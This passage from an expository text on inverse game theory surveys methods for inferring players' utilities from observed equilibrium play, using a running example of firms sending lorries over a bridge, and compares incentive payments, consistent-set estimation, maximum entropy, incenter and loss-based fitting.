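The total payment grows in proportion to the number of rounds. While measuring one player's utilities, the observer pays that player about 1 a round and each of the others about 2, in a game where nobody can win more than 1. Zhang and colleagues show that in some games no method can pay much less. For example, if one player prefers an action that gives all the others a payoff of zero whatever they do, the observer can learn about the others' utilities only by paying that player to choose a different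 action in every round.

In return, the observer can reach joint actions that the players would never have chosen. An observer with less power may fail to learn the utilities. Zhang and colleagues cite a result by Yizhou Zhang, Yian Ma and Eric Mazumdar that a leader who can change only their own strategy can't learn the follower's utilities without further assumptions or knowledge of how the follower learns. The leader in the patrol example could learn them because the poacher responded to each policy in a known way.

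An observer who pays must know who the players are, what actions they have and the range of their utilities. The observer must also see every player's action in each round, and be able to send private signals and pay for individual actions. The utilities have to stay the same throughout, which is a strong requirement over billions of rounds. Each payment must also add its exact amount to the player's utility. That assumption fails if a drivers' cooperative resents being paid to leave a bridge empty, or if a firm values its second million less than its first. The observer would then wrongly attribute the difference to the game.

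## How should one estimate and use a whole set of possible utilities?

Features, payments and changing constraints can narrow the set of utilities that fit the observed play, but they often leave more than one. The observer can then report a single utility profile or describe the whole set. In the bridge example, where firm 1's ideal number may be $a - b\,x_2$ thousand lorries, the second day's traffic showed only that $a - b/2 = 1$. If the observer reports $a=1$ and $b=0$, the model fits perfectly, but readers will conclude that firm 1 ignores its rival, which the data don't show.

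Barbara and colleagues argue for estimating the whole set of possible utilities first and leaving any choice among them for later. People with different purposes can then work from the same estimate. A regulator who learns that the game is symmetric can add that as a condition, and an auction designer can look for rules that work well for every member of the set. Kuleshov and Schrijvers point out that the whole set also shows how much confidence to place in an assumption about the model.

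### Describing the set with linear inequalities

Kuleshov and Schrijvers show how to describe the set of possible utilities when there are many players. If ten drivers each choose among five routes, there are $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$ joint actions, and one driver's payoff table has an entry for each. But if the delay on a road depends only on how many drivers use it, and there are 20 roads, 200 numbers are enough. Games with such a compact description are called succinct. In these games, each player's utility is a sum of unknown parameters, and the joint action determines which parameters are included.

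They work with correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator such as a traffic light draws a joint action and tells each player their part, and nobody gains by doing something else. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' draws are independent. For player $i$ and every pair of actions $j$ and $k$, the equilibrium gives one linear inequality in the vector of parameters $v_i$:

$$c_{ijk} \cdot v_i \ge 0.$$

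The coefficients $c_{ijk}$ measure how much more often each parameter counts when the player takes action $j$ as instructed than when they switch to $k$. For congestion games, scheduling games and several other families, a computer can find these coefficients in polynomial time without listing the joint actions. So finding utilities that explain a Nash equilibrium is easy in these games, although finding a Nash equilibrium from known utilities is intractable in general, even with two players. If the drivers face different road closures on different days, each day adds more inequalities to the same list.

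This requires the observer to know each game's structure, meaning who affects whom. If the observer has three candidate structures for each of 20 games, there are about 3.5 billion combinations. For any one combination, the utilities that fit the observed play are the solutions of a linear program. But Kuleshov and Schrijvers prove that finding both structures and utilities that fit is NP-hard, provided each player must care about their own action in at least one situation.

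The proof starts from 3SAT, like Galambos's proof for unobserved games. Each clause becomes a game, and each variable becomes a player who chooses "true" or "false". In every game, an extra player with only one action has a link to one of the clause's three variables, but the observer doesn't know which. The observed choices imply that players are indifferent when they have no link, so they must have a strict preference when they do. A player who has a link in one game and chooses "true" there can't have a link in another game where they choose "false". Finding links that fit all the games therefore means choosing one condition to make true in each clause, without contradictions.

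### Measuring the size of the set

It is hard to see from a list of inequalities how much the utilities can vary. *Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations* measures this by the diameter of the set, the largest difference between two of its members in any single payoff. The method also allows the utilities to change slightly between observations. The observer chooses a distance in advance, and a game belongs to the set if, for each observation, some game within that distance of it has the observed equilibrium. To compute the diameter, the method finds the two members that differ most in each payoff, which takes 200 linear programs for two players with ten actions each.

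The diameter of the set of possible utilities is infinite if the observer sees only equilibria, because constant games always fit and the constant can be any number. Known payments to the players rule out constant games, but the diameter is still infinite because adding any constant to a player's payoffs leaves the equilibria unchanged. To get a finite diameter, the observer needs information such as the players' average payoffs or the payoff from staying out of a market.

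In one simulation, ten firms competed on quantity and had linear costs, typically about 0.01 per unit, that varied slightly between observations. The average diameter was 0.0033 after one observation, 0.00033 after ten and 0.000066 after a hundred, so the uncertainty fell from a third of the typical cost to less than 1 per cent of it. But the observer knew exactly how the price depended on output, so each firm's output revealed its marginal cost on that occasion, and only the small variations remained to be averaged out.

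The same approach can test whether any member of the set has a given property. In another simulation, the observer saw 500 equilibria of a game in which two firms decide whether to enter a market, and tested whether a zero-sum game could explain them. For each game that fit, the firms' payoffs were added together at each of the four outcomes, and the absolute values of these totals were summed. A zero-sum game would give zero, but the sum was at least 15 when the observer knew of payments to the firms and at least 21 when the observer knew their average payoffs. The observer could therefore reject every zero-sum game without knowing the true game.

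### Estimating the set from a sample of play

An observer of mixed strategies sees how often the players took each action, not the underlying probabilities. Suppose the row player in matching pennies shows heads in 51 of 100 rounds. If the observer treats 51 per cent as the equilibrium probability, the column player's equation excludes the true game, in which heads and tails have equal stakes. Demanding that the estimated set contain the truth would therefore be too strict. It makes more sense to ask how far the estimated set $\hat S$ is from the correct set $S$, and Barbara and colleagues use the Hausdorff distance:

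$$H(S,\hat S) = \max\Big\{ \sup_{u \in S}\, \inf_{\hat u \in \hat S} \|u-\hat u\|_\infty,\;\; \sup_{\hat u \in \hat S}\, \inf_{u \in S} \|u-\hat u\|_\infty \Big\}.$$

Here $\|u-\hat u\|_\infty$ is the largest difference between $u$ and $\hat u$ in any payoff. If the distance between the sets is less than $\epsilon$, every member of either set is within $\epsilon$ of some member of the other in every payoff. If the observer uses the estimated set to calculate bounds on an expected payoff, those bounds are then off by at most $\epsilon$. Bounds on the gain from switching actions are off by at most $2\epsilon$.

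Barbara and colleagues study a two-player game in which each player has $n$ actions and payoffs lie between −1 and 1. (The paper uses losses, restated here as utilities.) Their procedure treats the observed frequencies as if they were the true probabilities and returns every payoff table for which those frequencies are an equilibrium.

No procedure can guarantee a small error if players may use some actions arbitrarily rarely. In the earlier example with two actions and an opponent who always does the same thing, if the player takes the first action with a tiny positive probability $\pi$, the two actions must be equally good. If $\pi = 0$, the second only has to be at least as good as the first. A payoff of −1 for the first action and 1 for the second therefore fits only when $\pi = 0$, and the nearest payoffs that fit when $\pi$ is positive are 0 and 0. The two sets of possible payoffs are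 thus a distance of 1 apart, however small $\pi$ is.

An observer needs about three million rounds to be 95 per cent sure of seeing an action that has a one-in-a-million probability, and more for rarer actions. An observer who never sees the action can still report the inequality. If the player does use the action, the set it defines is too large, but it contains all the payoffs that fit.

The problem becomes solvable if every action that a player uses has a probability of at least $\pi_{\min}$. To get within $\epsilon$ of the correct set with probability $1-\delta$, the observer then needs a number of rounds of order

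$$\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\log\frac{1}{1-\pi_{\min}}} + \frac{n + \log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

No method can do better, except by constant and logarithmic factors. The first term is the number of rounds needed to see every action the players use, and the second is the number needed to estimate the probability of each action. With ten actions, $\pi_{\min} = 0.01$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 95 per cent confidence, the terms are about 300 and 1,300, before constant factors.

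The proof adjusts each payoff table that fits the true probabilities so that it fits the observed frequencies. It lowers the payoffs of the better actions until all the actions the player uses are equally good against those frequencies, and lowers the payoffs of unused actions enough that none of them is better. It then scales the whole table down slightly so that every payoff is between −1 and 1 again. No payoff changes by more than four times the total error in the opponent's frequencies.

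Players may also be only approximately in equilibrium, so that nobody can gain more than $\alpha$ by switching. In the two-action example, a player who takes the worse action with probability $\pi$ loses $\pi$ times the difference in payoffs, so this difference can be at most $\alpha/\pi$. Since payoffs can't differ by more than 2 anyway, this bound has no effect when $\pi$ is below $\alpha/2$, and very rare actions no longer cause a sudden jump in the set of possible utilities.

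But the set is still sensitive to actions with probabilities around $\alpha/2$. If $\alpha = 0.01$, a probability of 0.005 allows a difference of 2, while 0.0065 allows only 1.54, and it takes many rounds to tell such small probabilities apart. The required number of rounds is of order

$$\frac{n + \log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2 \alpha}$$

when $\epsilon$ is small compared with $1/\sqrt n$. With ten actions, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 95 per cent confidence, that is about 130,000 for $\alpha = 0.01$, again before constant factors. A larger $\alpha$ makes the set easier to estimate but also less informative, because any game whose payoffs all lie within $\alpha$ of one another fits all possible play.

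### Maximum entropy

Choosing a single member of the set requires a rule. One popular rule is to maximise entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution is spread, but the results depend on which distribution the rule applies to. Kuleshov and Schrijvers suggest maximising the entropy of the utility parameters, which must be non-negative and add up to one, to avoid constant utilities in games where each player's payoff depends only on neighbours in a network. But this rule selects the constant utilities it was meant to avoid, because entropy is highest when all the parameters are equal, and equal parameters always fit in these games.

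*Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2013) applies the rule to predictions of joint play instead. It assumes that all players share the same unknown weights on known features. A player's regret is the most they could have gained, on average, by deviating in some consistent way, such as replacing one action with another. For every possible choice of weights, the predicted play must have no more regret than the observed play. Among the predictions that satisfy this condition, the method picks the one with the greatest entropy.

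Suppose two players always show heads, and the only feature is whether their pennies match. If both tossed fair coins instead, neither could gain by switching, whether they liked matching or not. So tossing coins satisfies the condition, and it has the greatest entropy of any play. The rule then predicts that the players will match only half the time, even though they always matched in the data.

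Stricter versions of the rule give different predictions. If the predicted play must also bring the same utility as the observed play for all weights, the rule predicts two heads half the time and two tails half the time. If each deviation must bring the same gain or loss as in the data, the rule predicts two heads every time. Waugh and colleagues use both conditions in their final experiments.

*Computational Rationalization* proves that the maximum-entropy prediction has the smallest worst-case log-loss among all predictions that satisfy the regret condition. Log-loss is larger when a forecast gives a lower probability to what the players actually do, so this is a guarantee about forecasting. The calculation also produces weights that one can read as utilities, but each deviation has its own set of weights, and these sets need not agree on one utility function. According to the original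 2011 version of the paper, the method performed exceptionally well with observations of only 0.1 per cent of the game. The later version also applies the method to hotel chains' decisions about entering markets in Texas.

### Smooth utilities and central ones

Bertsimas, Gupta and Paschalidis (2013), in *Data-Driven Estimation in Equilibrium using Inverse Optimization*, start from a way of writing the equilibrium condition known as a variational inequality. If utilities are concave and each player has their own convex feasible set, a joint action $x$ is an equilibrium exactly when

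$$\sum_i \nabla_{x_i} u_i(x)\cdot(y_i - x_i) \le 0 \qquad \text{for every feasible } y.$$

This condition means that no feasible change looks profitable to players who judge it by the slopes of their utilities at $x$. For imperfect data, the method replaces the zero with a residual for each observation and minimizes the residuals. This minimization is a linear program if the utilities are linear in the unknown parameters and the constraints are linear. The method works even when the utilities allow several equilibria or when players are at the edge of their feasible sets.

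If the observer doesn't assume a formula, many functions may fit perfectly. Bertsimas and colleagues then choose the one with the smallest norm, which in their framework means the smoothest. A simple version of this rule for firm 1 would minimise $a^2 + b^2$ subject to $a - b/2 = 1$. This gives $a = 0.8$ and $b = -0.4$, so the firm would send 800 lorries if its rival closed down and 400 more for every 1,000 that the rival sends. But if the observer measures the rival's traffic in hundreds of lorries instead of thousands, the same rule implies that firm 1 would send only 38 lorries if its rival closed down. Bertsimas and colleagues say they aim for good predictions and don't claim the fitted model reflects reality.

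*Inverse Game Theory: An Incenter-Based Approach* (Cui, Yu and colleagues, 2025) chooses a central member of the set. When utilities are linear in their parameters, the parameter vectors that fit form a cone. Its incenter is the vector whose angle to the nearest edge is as large as possible, so ruling it out would take the largest disturbance in the data. In the earlier example of a firm that fills two bridges to their limits, the components of its gradient can be any non-negative numbers. The incenter gives them equal values and can be wrong by at most 45 degrees, whereas a vector on the edge of the cone could be wrong by 90. That is a sensible compromise, but the data don't show that the firm values the bridges equally.

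Cui and colleagues compared their methods with others on 50 simulated price-setting games between two firms and 50 simulated quantity-setting games between three. Each game had 500 observations for fitting and 500 for testing, and they normalised the parameter vectors before measuring errors. Their best method, which also requires the players' gradients to have a property called monotonicity, gave these average errors:

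| Error | Incenter with monotonicity | Best method not based on the incenter |
|---|---|---|
| parameters, price game | 0.663 | 0.979 |
| parameters, quantity game | 0.562 | 1.089 |
| predicted outputs, quantity game | 1.245 | 3.203 |

These are clear improvements, but the estimated parameters are still far from the true ones. If the normalised vectors have length 1, an error of 0.562 means the estimated and true vectors are about 33 degrees apart.

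The structure of the simulated games partly explains this. In the price game, only one number describing economic conditions changes between observations. As long as no price hits a limit, both equilibrium prices change linearly with that number, so 500 observations give only two independent equations for the four unknowns in each firm's utility. In the quantity game, adding the same amount to the level of demand and to every firm's unit cost leaves all profits unchanged. No method could determine these parameters from the observed outputs, so the estimates must depend partly on the rule and on prior assumptions.

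### Fitting imperfect play

When players make mistakes or the observer records their actions inaccurately, there may be no utilities that fit exactly. Konstantakopoulos, Ratliff and colleagues (2017), in *A Robust Utility Learning Framework via Inverse Optimization*, dealt with this problem when estimating utilities from votes on shared lighting in a building on the Berkeley campus. They minimised violations of the first-order conditions, restricted the parameters to rule out constant utilities, and judged the estimates by how well they forecast.

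Feik and colleagues measure the violations differently. Their suboptimality loss adds up how much each player could really gain by changing only their own action:

$$\ell_{\text{sub}} = \sum_i \max_{y_i}\big[u_i(y_i, x_{-i}) - u_i(x)\big].$$

The variational-inequality loss $\ell_{\text{VI}}$ uses the slope at the observed action instead. Suppose a firm can send up to 2,000 lorries and has the utility $-(x_1-1)^2$, where $x_1$ is the number of lorries in thousands. It sends its ideal 1,000, but the observer records 1,100. The suboptimality loss is only 0.01, the utility the firm would gain by moving from 1,100 to 1,000. The slope at 1,100 is −0.2, and following it down to zero lorries gives a variational-inequality loss of 0.22, which is 22 times as large. A program can reduce this loss by making the firm's estimated utility flatter, which brings the firm closer to indifference between its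 actions.

If $\ell_{\text{pred}}$ is the squared distance from the observed play to the nearest equilibrium that the estimated utilities imply, Feik and colleagues prove that

$$\Big(\mu - \frac L2\Big)\,\ell_{\text{pred}} \;\le\; \ell_{\text{sub}} \;\le\; \ell_{\text{VI}}.$$

Here $L$ bounds how curved each player's utility is in their own action, and $\mu$ measures how strongly the players' incentives together push them back towards equilibrium. When $\mu > L/2$, a small suboptimality loss guarantees accurate predictions for the observations used in the fit, but otherwise the inequality gives no guarantee. If utilities are linear in the player's own action, the suboptimality and variational-inequality losses are equal.

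To compare the losses, Feik and colleagues simulated 50 versions of their market with 20 firms and 7 submarkets, each with 20 observations for fitting and 50 for testing. Without noise, both losses gave almost perfect predictions. When the noise reached about 5 per cent of the size of the observed outputs, predictions based on the variational inequality suddenly became much worse, and with high noise they got even worse with more data. Predictions based on the suboptimality loss deteriorated much more slowly as noise increased, and improved with more data.

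These results are good evidence that the suboptimality loss is better for forecasting from noisy data, but they don't show that it finds the true utilities. In this market too, raising the demand for a product and every firm's cost of supplying it by the same amount changes nobody's profit. A regulator who wants to know how far prices exceed costs could therefore get the wrong answer from a model that forecasts output perfectly. In the ten-firm simulation, the observer could recover the costs because they already knew the demand.

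More generally, both losses are zero for every utility profile that fits exactly, so minimising them does not help the observer choose among those profiles.

### Predictions that hold for every utility that fits

An analyst who needs a prediction can often avoid choosing. It is enough to find the lowest and highest values of the prediction across the set. For firm 1, the second day of the bridge example gives $a = 1 + b/2$. Suppose that on another day the bridge takes 1,350 lorries, and firm 1 sends 1,100 and firm 2 sends 250. The bridge is full, so firm 1's ideal number is at least 1,100:

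$$a - \frac b4 \ge 1.1, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad b \ge 0.4.$$

If the analyst also assumes that firm 1 never withdraws more than one lorry for each one its rival adds, $b$ is at most 1. The predictions then have these limits:

| New situation | Fewest lorries from firm 1 | Most lorries from firm 1 |
|---|---|---|
| firm 2 sends 500, plenty of room | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| firm 2 sends 250, plenty of room | 1,100 | 1,250 |
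| firm 2 closes down, plenty of room | 1,200 | 1,500 |
| firm 2 closes down, bridge takes 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In the last row, the prediction is exact even though the utility function is not identified, because firm 1 wants to send at least 1,000 lorries under every utility that fits. Under every such utility, firm 1 also sends fewer lorries when its rival sends more. That conclusion and the lower limits follow from the data and the formula for the ideal number. The upper limits of 1,250 and 1,500 also depend on the assumption that $b$ is at most 1, without which those two rows would have no upper limit.

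Each limit here comes from a linear program, because the prediction is linear in $a$ and $b$. The calculation is harder when both players can react, since each utility profile may have several equilibria and the limits must cover them all. Limits on the players' welfare would be infinite because the shift is unknown.

If firm 2 closed down, a bridge built for 1,500 lorries an hour would have enough room under every utility in the set. The smallest-norm rule would select $b = 0.4$ and predict 1,200 lorries an hour, so a bridge built for that number might have to turn away 300 an hour.
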